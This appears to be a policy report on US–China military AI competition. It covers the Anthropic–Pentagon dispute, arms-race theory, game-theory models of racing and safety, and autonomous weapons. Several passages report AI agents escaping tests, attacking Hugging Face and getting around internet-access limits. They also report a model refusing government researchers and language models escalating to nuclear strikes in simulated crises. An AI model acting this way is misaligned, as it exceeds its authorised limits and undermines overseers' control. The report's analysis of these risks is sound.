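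American use of force in 2026 probably matters more to Beijing than any document. The United States struck first against both Venezuela and Iran, and within two months Venezuela's leader was in American custody and Iran's was dead. When Trump renamed the Defense Department the Department of War in September 2025, Hegseth said it would go on offence, "not just on defense". A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the United States might attack a government it dislikes, even while it talks about deterrence.

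But neither country had nuclear weapons, so these operations are weak evidence of what Washington would risk against China. The United States was far stronger than China for decades after 1949 and never invaded it. Beijing may see the operations mainly as a reason to want a large nuclear arsenal.

### Anthropic's two limits

If governments can abandon their own promises this easily, an AI company might try to hold them to limits through its terms of sale, as Anthropic did. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always excluded mass surveillance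 of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most but kept two, on using Claude to run lethal weapons and on using it for surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet run lethal weapons reliably, and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI can do. Hegseth's January strategy then required an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, but the Pentagon would not put that in the contract.

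On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare the company a supply chain risk. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and too valuable to give up.

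Anthropic refused. On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to switch. Hegseth then told all military contractors to end any business with the company. The war with Iran began the next day.

On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the measures before her on 26 March, and the government appealed a week later, according to a brief by Anthropic (2026). In April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation because it did not want judges deciding how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The two courts also reached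 opposite results in their final rulings.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | Unlawful, by Judge Lin, 27 August | Lawful, by two judges to one, 25 September |
| Court's view of the motive | Retaliation for criticising the government | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Position in late November | Lin's permanent injunction blocks it | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

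The Pentagon can therefore keep Anthropic's products out of its own contracts, but it cannot stop its contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. The Pentagon said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in Maven.

The two courts read similar evidence differently. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit relied partly on a case in which Claude refused to answer researchers at a government agency. Lin, who had examined what appears to be the same episode, found that the Centers for Disease Control had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

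Lin's account of the motive is more convincing. Anthropic's refusal explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, which everyone agrees it is allowed to do, but not why it would try to ban contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. The refusal also does not explain why a senior Pentagon official told Amodei, the day after the designation, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

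Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse expects this one to, because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The court had not decided by late November.

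### Whether a supplier can bind a state

Anthropic's limits only weakly constrained the Pentagon because they existed only in the contract. The company could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, and could not change or switch off a model already running on military systems. If it had learned of a breach some other way, it could have gone to court or withheld the next model. Hegseth also had other suppliers, which he said had never raised such concerns.

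Limits trained into the model would be harder to ignore, but the Washington ruling lets the Pentagon treat those as grounds for exclusion too. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority found a risk in how Anthropic trains Claude, because the training could constrain military operations even if the company never touched the model again. If the ruling stands, a company that makes its limits more binding will also strengthen the Pentagon's legal grounds for excluding it.

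Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) raises the question of how far this reasoning extends, for example whether it covers a logistics company that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection. Suppliers would have more power if they all insisted on the same limits. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but only in a personal capacity, and both companies supply the Pentagon.

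Beijing would have learned little if the Pentagon had accepted the two limits, because one protects Americans and the other would still have let a person order an attack on China. The Pentagon's refusal is not strong evidence of aggressive plans either, because most governments would dislike giving a company a say in how they fight. Suppose Beijing is 60 percent sure that Washington is defensive. If every aggressive government and nine in ten defensive ones would refuse such limits, the refusal lowers Beijing's confidence only to about 57 percent.

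An American company can sue the Pentagon and win, which a Chinese company could hardly expect to do against the PLA. That is some evidence that law restrains the US government. But Lin's decision concerned free speech, fair procedure and the limits of Hegseth's legal powers. No court has ordered the Pentagon to accept restrictions on how it uses AI.

### What the two governments have agreed

The two governments have also made commitments to each other. Their accounts agree less closely as the subject widens beyond nuclear weapons.

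| Commitment | American account | Chinese account | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use, Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision | The same | How far software may shape the decision |
| Dialogue and incident channel, Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | What counts as an incident |
| Military decisions, Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans always involved | AI should remain "under human control" | Which decisions, and what the human must do |

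Presidents Biden and Xi made the Lima statement. A month later, Congress wrote into law that AI should not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. Neither side can check whether the other keeps the Lima promise, but both probably do, since few leaders would want to give software the decision to use nuclear weapons. Because the promise is so easy to keep, keeping it reveals little about either side's intentions.

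The Biden administration also held one formal meeting with China on AI risks, in Geneva in May 2024. The new dialogue revives that idea, and the White House said the next exchange would take place by November. The White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026) reported that China's statement used "AI".

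The United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence to exchange views on risks and benefits. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that such talks must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

The incident channel could be more useful, although neither side has said what would count as an incident or what it would tell the other. Some people compare it to the Cold War's red telephone (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Suppose American AI agents escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and broke into Chinese power companies. Washington could call to say it was an accident, but an attacker would say that too. Washington would be more convincing if it also told Beijing which computers the agents were using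 and how to shut them out, because an attacker would not want to give up its access.

Communication in a crisis also requires both governments to be willing to talk. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs, and Beijing declined.

The Shenzhen understanding of 19 November is the broadest and the vaguest. The day after Trump met Xi, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI [super intelligence] makes". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes him saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". News reports rely on this interview rather than on an agreed text.

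The version that requires humans to take part in every decision means a person has to consider each target, while under the version that covers only the launch of a major operation, a president could approve a war and leave every later decision to software. Even the stricter version might change little, because the Israeli officers who spent about 20 seconds on each name from Lavender would have satisfied it.

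China's account is weaker. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff, 2026). The quotation does not mention weapons and could equally refer to the danger of a civilian system escaping its makers' control. Bessent may have accurately reported what the two men said in private, but China has not publicly committed itself to his version.

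Outsiders could not check either version, since a strike looks the same whether a person or a program approved it. The promise would also change little for the United States at present, because American commanders already say that people make the final decisions. Keeping it could put the United States at a disadvantage if jamming or the speed of fighting favored whichever side first took people out of those decisions.

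Neither leader treated the agreement as an end to the competition. Bessent said the United States "must stay ahead" and called Chinese models dangerous. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" on 20 November and then repeated that whoever wins in AI wins. The White House did not answer Frudd's request for further comment on the agreement before publication.

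A law would make it harder for the United States to break its side of the promise. In June, before the summit, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human accountability and judgement as the armed forces adopt AI, but Congress has passed neither. A Chinese law would reassure Washington less, because the PLA answers to the Communist Party and no Chinese court could enforce the law against it.

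## Whether this is an arms race, and of what kind

Trump treats the competition with China as a race when he says that whoever wins in AI wins. Many officials and journalists go further and call it an arms race. But countries routinely buy new weapons without racing anyone. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed a stricter definition with two main tests. Two comparable rivals must both be raising their military spending unusually fast, and each must be doing so because of the other. He put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 percent, which can reach 20 to 25.

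Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, applied this definition in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) and concluded that there was no AI arms race. His evidence on spending is now out of date.

### How fast spending is growing

Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, or 0.7 percent of its budget. In an October 2025 interview with Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1 percent. He called the contest with China an "adoption competition", which will favour the armed forces that are better at changing how they work.

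AI's share was too small to drive total defence spending, since doubling an item that takes up 1 percent of a budget raises the budget by only 1 percent. But AI spending itself could still have been growing quickly. One percent of the roughly $850 billion budget for 2025 is $8.5 billion, which implies growth since 2020 of about 11 percent a year, or 6 percent after inflation, slightly above Wallace's normal range. The comparison is rough, because the earlier figure covers only research and development and analysts don't agree on what counts as AI.

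The budget request for fiscal year 2027 is much larger. Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight* reports that the Pentagon wants nearly $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from $225.9 million the year before. That is nearly 240 times as much, but much of the increase seems to be bookkeeping. A Pentagon official said the request combines all work on unmanned systems for the first time, and the group could take up to five years to spend the money. Edwards (2026), in *Trump's FY27 Budget Proposal Includes $1.5T for Pentagon*, gives a fairer comparison. Spending on drones and defences against them would triple to more than $74 billion, and the whole defence budget would grow by 42 percent, both far above Wallace's threshold.

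Most of the drone money is not for AI, however. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, breaks down the group's $53.6 billion:

| Purpose | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 |
| Defences against them | 14.4 |
| Supplying forces under attack | 13.5 |
| Autonomous systems that work together | 4.5 |
| Staff and institutions | 4.3 |

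Only the $4.5 billion is clearly for autonomy, and it is 0.3 percent of the total defence request. In October Hegseth also asked for a one-time sum of roughly $50 billion and spoke of building millions of attack drones in the coming years. It is unclear whether that sum would be added to the $53.6 billion or fund it.

These are requests, and one large increase is not enough to make an arms race. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* calls its recommendation the largest inflation-adjusted annual defence investment in American history. But it also says the budget would be only 3.22 percent of national output, well below the Cold War average.

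Wallace's definition requires both rivals to speed up, and the figures for China are much weaker evidence. China's official defence budget has recently grown by about 7 percent a year, which is between Wallace's normal and arms-race rates, but the budget does not show how much goes to AI. Frenkel and colleagues cite unnamed researchers who think China spends about as much on military AI as the United States. The PLA's published AI contracts are tiny by comparison, at $535.5 million over two years, but they leave out classified work. China's fastest known build-up is of nuclear weapons. The stockpile tripled in four years, growing by more than 30 percent a year, but AI probably had little to do with it.

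### Whether the two sides respond to each other

The best evidence that the United States and China are arming in response to each other is the American reaction to the Beijing military parade of September 2025. Frenkel and colleagues described that reaction in a New York Times investigation in April 2026. The parade included drones designed to fly into battle alongside fighter jets. Anduril then began making a similar drone, the Fury, in Ohio three months ahead of schedule, which one defence official described as part of an effort to close the gap with China.

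This is a clear but small case of one side reacting to the other. The US Air Force had picked the Fury for development in 2024, and Anduril had announced the Ohio factory in January 2025, eight months before the parade. The parade can explain why production started three months early, but the United States already wanted the aircraft. China may also have built its drones partly in response to the American programme.

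Much of the American growth has causes other than China. Fox News' *Pentagon jumps from $225M to $55B on drones* links the budget request to Ukraine and the Middle East, where cheap drones have forced defenders to use up expensive interceptors. The Indian Express' *Mutually automated destruction*, a longer version of the New York Times investigation, reports that Project Maven began because the Pentagon had more drone video than its analysts could watch. The Senate committee names China first among the threats behind its spending, but also lists Russia, Iran and North Korea.

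The PLA's many requests for ways to find ships and counter American satellites show that it is preparing to fight the United States, but not that any American purchase made China buy more or sooner. Combat drones come closest to an arms race, because both countries are building similar aircraft and watching each other's factories and parades. Military AI as a whole doesn't clearly meet either test.

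Responding to a rival can also be a mistake. The political scientist Charles Glaser calls a build-up suboptimal when it is "poorly matched" to a state's security environment (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). In 1955 the Soviet Union reportedly flew the same few bombers past foreign observers several times at an air show. American intelligence predicted a huge Soviet bomber fleet, and Washington built more bombers in response, but the predicted fleet never appeared. The Beijing parade could mislead Washington in the same way. Arming can still be reasonable even if the rival will respond, for example when new technology is about to make a country's existing weapons obsolete.

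### The commercial race in models

AI companies also race each other, but mainly for customers. They spend enormous sums and respond to one another's releases within weeks. But many of the closest rivalries are between American companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and most of the money does not go into weapons. Scharre pointed out in 2021 that adding private spending would make the total look more like a race but less like an arms race.

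CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* objects that AI is not a weapon and that there is no agreed way to measure who is ahead. Lawfare adds that the word "race" suggests a finish line, and there may not be one, since a company that releases the best model in September can lose its lead in November. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the word only for a contest with a definite goal, which in their view would be a decisive strategic advantage. They saw no such race in 2025, partly because researchers still moved between the leading laboratories and countries, and companies still gave away many of their best models.

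Companies can profit from confusing the commercial contest with the military one. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks, a China specialist, as saying that people in Washington can get anything done if they "attach the word China" to it. That is a reason to check companies' claims about China, but it does not make them false. The two contests are also partly connected, because the Pentagon buys commercial models and, in cyber operations, a better commercial model can be a better weapon almost immediately.

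### Two games

Even if no race to superintelligence has begun, both governments have to decide whether to start one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does. The first column below gives their payoffs for Washington, and Beijing's are the mirror image. The second column swaps the top two payoffs, so that holding back together is better than racing alone. This makes the game a trust dilemma, which is how Katzke and Futerman see the choice.

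| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Washington races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| Washington holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if Beijing holds back, Washington gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If Beijing races, Washington gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases. Beijing reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

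In the trust dilemma, Washington's best choice depends on what it expects Beijing to do. If p is the chance that Beijing holds back, holding back is worth 4p to Washington and racing is worth

3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2

Holding back is better when p is above two-thirds. At 80 percent, its expected payoff is 3.2, compared with 2.8 for racing. At 50 percent, it is 2, compared with 2.5 for racing. The threshold depends on the payoffs, which are invented here. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, it is only 11 percent.

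Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum later revise their table, lowering the value of a joint race from 2 to 1 because of its dangers and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because it may not bring dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But in the revised table racing is still never worse than holding back. Both choices are worth 3 if the rival holds back, and racing is worth 1 rather than 0 if the rival races, so a government with any doubt that its rival will hold back would race.

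Their better argument is that racing makes a rival more likely to race. Suppose, in the original prisoner's dilemma, that Beijing will certainly race if Washington does but has an 80 percent chance of holding back if Washington holds back. Racing is then worth 2 to Washington, and holding back is worth 2.4. The argument holds only if Beijing can see what Washington is doing in time to respond.

Which table fits AI depends mainly on how much a lone winner would gain and how likely it would be to suffer a disaster, such as losing control of its AI or provoking a war. If safe dominance is worth 100, joint restraint 60 and disaster 0, racing alone is worse than joint restraint only when the chance of disaster is above 40 percent. If rivals could still resist the winner, so that winning is worth only 70, the threshold falls to about 14 percent. A lone racer would have no close rival and could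 take more care, which lowers its risk of disaster and makes the prisoner's dilemma more likely to fit.

For drones, the prisoner's dilemma is usually the better description, because building them carries little risk of catastrophe for the builder. But a country that falls behind can build more drones the following year, so both sides have a reason to respect a limit, because each knows the other can retaliate if it cheats. If a lead in superintelligence were decisive, the country that fell behind would have no later chance to catch up or retaliate.

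### Trading safety for speed

The games above treat racing as a yes-or-no choice. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how much safety competing teams would give up to win. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, defined as capability minus safety level, builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that this AI works properly rather than causing a disaster.

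A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
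| 2 | 1 | 0 percent | 33 percent | 42 percent |
| 5 | 1 | 60 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 percent | 19 percent | 23 percent |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20 percent | 44 percent | 45 percent |

More teams usually mean more danger. If a team knows neither its own capability nor its rivals', cutting safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But it bears the added risk only if it wins, which is less likely with more rivals, so it has less to lose by cutting safety. However, extra teams can reduce the danger if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams then cut safety and adding teams makes a strong winner more likely.

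In the model, information about capability surprisingly makes disaster more likely. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a team with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 percent risk of disaster, while a team with a lead of 1 or more takes no risk. This partly supports Aschenbrenner, who wanted a large US lead to allow time for safety. It also suggests that a close race between the United States and China is dangerous, although a lead in the model can't be converted into months.

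The result is a weaker argument against inspections than it seems. In the model, teams learn about each other's capability but never check each other's safety, and they cannot make agreements. Inspectors could check safety and make agreements possible. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

The model also assumes that teams choose once and cannot slow down later, spy on each other or sabotage a rival, and that safety always slows them down. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that it assumes a disaster hurts every team equally, too. The model also leaves out small accidents, which could warn a team before a large one.

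*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that can speed up, slow down or stop AI development at any time. In the model, both race if the risk of disaster is low. At intermediate risk, racing and holding back together are both stable outcomes, so the result can depend on what each company expects the other to do. Faster progress on safety makes holding back more likely but never rules out a race.

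Information about rivals can also make pacing easier to sustain once companies can react to each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a result by Fudenberg and Koh that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. A company that cannot see its rival's progress cannot tell whether the rival is still pacing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, there is no pacing to sustain, so knowing about a close rival only increases the pressure to cut corners.

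There is little evidence about how real people behave in such a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants took more risks when behind. But the race was short, the risk fell only on the person taking it, and the finding came from an exploratory analysis. Governments might behave similarly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

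### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 several American companies slowed down though no agreement required them to. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. In September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

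These pauses show that competition does not always push companies to ignore danger. They fit the newer model better than the older one, because the companies slowed down after accidents raised their estimate of the risk. An accident can also bring investigations and lost customers, so a company may pause for its own sake even if it cares little about harm to others.

The early pauses required little sacrifice, however. Two weeks is 5 to 8 percent of a lead of six to nine months, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, soon after its first pause. Shelving a finished model was probably a bigger sacrifice, since competitors could win customers in the meantime. But OpenAI already had a leading model on sale, and its closest competitor, Anthropic, had slowed some of its own work. A six-month pause while a Chinese company was catching up would be a harder test.

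## Autonomous weapons: incentives, escalation and rules

AI companies slowed some of their work in 2026 after their agents misbehaved. Armed forces find it harder to slow down, because an enemy can exploit hesitation within minutes. Autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets by themselves, are therefore a hard test of whether rivals can keep people in control.

### Degrees of autonomy

A military system can be autonomous in one function and not in another. The American Global Hawk surveillance aircraft can fly itself across an ocean but carries no weapons. The Phalanx gun is fixed to a warship's deck, but it can fire without a human command. The functions that matter for both the law and the risk of escalation are choosing a target and attacking it.

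| System | What the person does | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quadcopter attack drone | Chooses the target and steers all the way | Keeps the drone stable |
| Drone with final guidance, as in Ukraine | Chooses the target on a screen | Steers the last kilometre or so |
| Switchblade 600 loitering munition | Chooses the target and can call off the attack | Circles, then follows the target |
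| Phalanx gun in automatic mode | Switches it on and can switch it off | Detects, selects and shoots at incoming missiles |
| Harpy loitering munition | Chooses the area and the kind of radar to attack | Finds a radar and dives into it |
| Swarm, as planners imagine it | Sets the mission and its limits | Shares out the search and the targets |

Weapons that choose their own targets existed long before modern AI. The Phalanx, a ship-mounted gun that shoots down missiles, has been in service since 1980. In the 1990s Israel sold China the Harpy, a loitering munition, which is a drone that waits over an area and destroys itself when it attacks. The Harpy attacks radars. Both weapons could work without modern AI because an incoming missile or a working military radar is easy to recognise. Better AI extends the method to military targets such as trucks and people, which are harder to tell apart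 from civilian ones.

Military writers say a person is "in the loop" if the weapon needs their approval for each attack, and "on the loop" if the weapon attacks by itself while they watch and can stop it. People with the same label can have very different amounts of control. Suppose software proposes 100 targets, 10 of them wrong. A reviewer with time and separate intelligence might reject eight of the ten, while one who sees only the software's own summary for 20 seconds might reject two. Both are in the loop, and both would satisfy a rule that a human must approve every strike.

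In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado over the Iraq–Kuwait border and killed its two crew. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as a missile, and the soldiers believed it. British investigators noted that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and trust the system. People can also misread correct information from software. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard, thinking it was diving at them, although the ship's computers recorded it climbing.

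Limits on time, place and type of target can give more human control over an attack than requiring a person to approve each target. For example, a captain who switches on a Phalanx gun for ten minutes in empty ocean approves no individual shot, but probably has more control over what is destroyed than an officer who approves hundreds of names from a list.

### What rivalry does to human control

The first weakness of a remotely piloted weapon is its radio link. When jamming cuts the link, the weapon can crash, return to base or continue by itself. Ukraine's guided drones continue towards a target that a pilot has already chosen. The next step is to let a drone that has lost contact search for a target, so that the same number of drones can make more attacks. Fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect, offers an alternative, and both sides in Ukraine also fly drones that trail one. A 20-kilometre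 cable keeps the pilot in control, but it is too short for a drone crossing the Taiwan Strait.

Missile defence leaves little time for a person to approve each shot. A ship's radar 20 metres above the sea can detect a missile flying at five metres only once it is within about 28 kilometres. At 800 metres a second, the missile arrives 35 seconds later. An officer who needs five seconds to approve each shot could deal with at most seven missiles, and fewer because interceptors take time to reach their targets. If the enemy fires ten, the crew has to let the software fire without approval or accept that some missiles will get through.

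Attacking with many drones has a similar effect. If each of 200 drones needs a decision every five minutes, one operator would have to make 40 decisions a minute, or one every 1.5 seconds. Twenty operators would have 30 seconds for each. An army could train more operators, but that takes money and people, and cheap drones are attractive largely because they save both.

In each case, the side that removes the person gains an advantage, which gives its rival more reason to do the same. Faster Chinese missiles leave American sailors less time to decide, and larger American swarms overload Chinese gunners. This pressure can lead both governments to let machines decide even if neither wants to. The pressure is weaker when an attack can wait. A bridge, for example, will still be there in an hour, so neither jamming nor speed is a good reason to attack it without a person's approval.

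### American and Chinese programmes

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to offset China's advantage in numbers. It was to cost about $1 billion over two budget years. By the deadline the armed forces reportedly had hundreds of the systems. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, for which the Pentagon requested nearly $54 billion, then took over the work.

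The group is also trying to reduce the number of operators. In January 2026 it offered $100 million in prizes for software that turns a commander's plain-language orders into instructions for many drones at once. A frontier model could help interpret these orders, but it could also misinterpret one and send the wrong instructions to every drone.

A separate programme, Drone Dominance, shows how quickly drones could outnumber the people available to operate them. Under a plan published in December 2025, the Pentagon would buy 30,000 small attack drones in the first phase at about $5,000 each, and 150,000 in the last at about $2,300 each. People would pilot many of them, so the programme is mainly evidence of mass production rather than autonomy.

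The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters. General Atomics' version first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's Fury in October. The Air Force has spoken of at least 1,000, at an expected price of $25 million to $30 million each, roughly a third of an F-35's. The aircraft would fly themselves, but the Air Force says a person will decide when they use weapons. Jamming between the fighter and its drones would make that rule harder to follow.

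China has similar aircraft, some of which it showed in the September 2025 parade, but publishes no production figures. The Jiutian, a large drone that its makers say can release swarms of smaller ones, first flew in December 2025. State television claimed in January 2026 that one soldier could supervise more than 200 drones, while the PLA procurement documents sought control of more than 80. But "supervise" may mean only that the soldier can see all the drones on a screen, and the televised demonstration did not include an opposing force.

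Neither country has shown that a large swarm can find and divide up targets under heavy jamming. Drones flying in formation, as in a light show, follow preprogrammed routes, whereas a real swarm has to keep working after losing a third of its drones, even when the rest can barely communicate.

### Coercion and the cost of fighting

Autonomous weapons could strengthen deterrence over Taiwan without giving either side much power to compel. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, said in 2024 that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" to delay an invasion while other forces arrived. If thousands of drones were already on the island, they could fight without American pilots having to join, so Beijing might find the threat easier to believe.

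Compellence is harder, because the attacker also has to stop when the victim complies. A drone that keeps searching for targets after it loses contact cannot receive the order to stop. If 50 such drones were still flying two hours after a ceasefire, the victim might conclude that complying had been pointless. Timers and limits on the search area reduce this problem but make the drones less effective, since an enemy can wait out a drone that switches itself off after an hour.

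Saving crews' lives may also make war more likely. In Powell's model, a war that destroys 20 percent of what two states are fighting over is worth starting if the balance of power is about to shift by more than 25 percentage points. If autonomous forces cut the loss to 10 percent, a shift of 11 points is enough. That assumes the machines replace soldiers without adding to the damage elsewhere. In a war between China and the United States, most of the potential loss comes from ruined economies and nuclear weapons, and removing pilots from aircraft would not reduce that loss.

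Losing a machine does, however, put less pressure on leaders to retaliate than losing a crew. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone. President Trump approved a strike, then called it off, saying that about 150 deaths would not have been proportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. Calling it off would have been much harder if a pilot had died. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg had military officers and other security professionals play through crises in which an enemy shot down an aircraft. Teams retaliated less when the aircraft was a drone.

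Governments that expect a milder response will send drones into more dangerous places, and their rivals will shoot more of them down. There may be more incidents, but with less danger in each.

### Escalation at machine speed

Financial markets give some idea of how automated systems can react to one another. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9 percent and largely recovered, mostly within half an hour, partly because trading programs responded to each other's sales. Scharre suggested in *Army of None* (2018) that autonomous weapons could produce a "flash war" in a similar way. Stock exchanges can halt trading and cancel trades made at absurd prices, but no authority can halt two armed forces or undo the sinking of a ship.

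How far such an exchange would go depends on the rules each side gives its machines. Suppose drones from two countries meet, one fires a single shot by mistake, and a reply follows every two seconds. If each side answers with 1.5 times as many shots as it received, the tenth reply, after 20 seconds, contains 58 shots. If a supervisor takes 30 seconds to notice and switch the weapons off, the latest reply by then contains more than 400 shots. If each side answers with only 0.8 times as many shots as it received, the exchange dies out without anyone intervening.

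Real weapons run out of ammunition and take time to reach their targets, which gives people a chance to intervene. Two groups of drones a kilometre apart leave far less time for this than two fleets hundreds of kilometres apart. Cyber systems allowed to retaliate against an apparent attacker may leave the least time, and they could hit the wrong country.

Autonomous weapons would also have to interpret signals that people understand from context. A navy may send a ship close to another to make a point, trusting the other captain to see that it isn't an attack. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a war game that Yuna Wong and colleagues at RAND set in a future Asia with widespread autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended, and Wong and colleagues thought machines would be worse than people at recognising when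 an opponent was trying to de-escalate. This was a single game with invented technology, so it helps identify possible problems but is weak evidence of how often they would occur.

### Language models in simulated crises

Unlike a drone's guidance program, a language model could advise someone deciding whether to go to war. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested how such models behave. In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight fictional countries for 14 turns. The copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from sending a message to a full nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The study tested five models in three starting scenarios: a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack.

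All five models escalated at times, including from the calm start, and sometimes jumped suddenly. Nuclear attacks were rare. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the further training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm, was the most prone to launch them. Its stated reason for one attack was roughly that it had the weapons and so might as well use them. All five models are now obsolete, so their scores matter less than the unpredictable jumps. The jumps are a concern because people may stop checking an adviser that is usually cautious.

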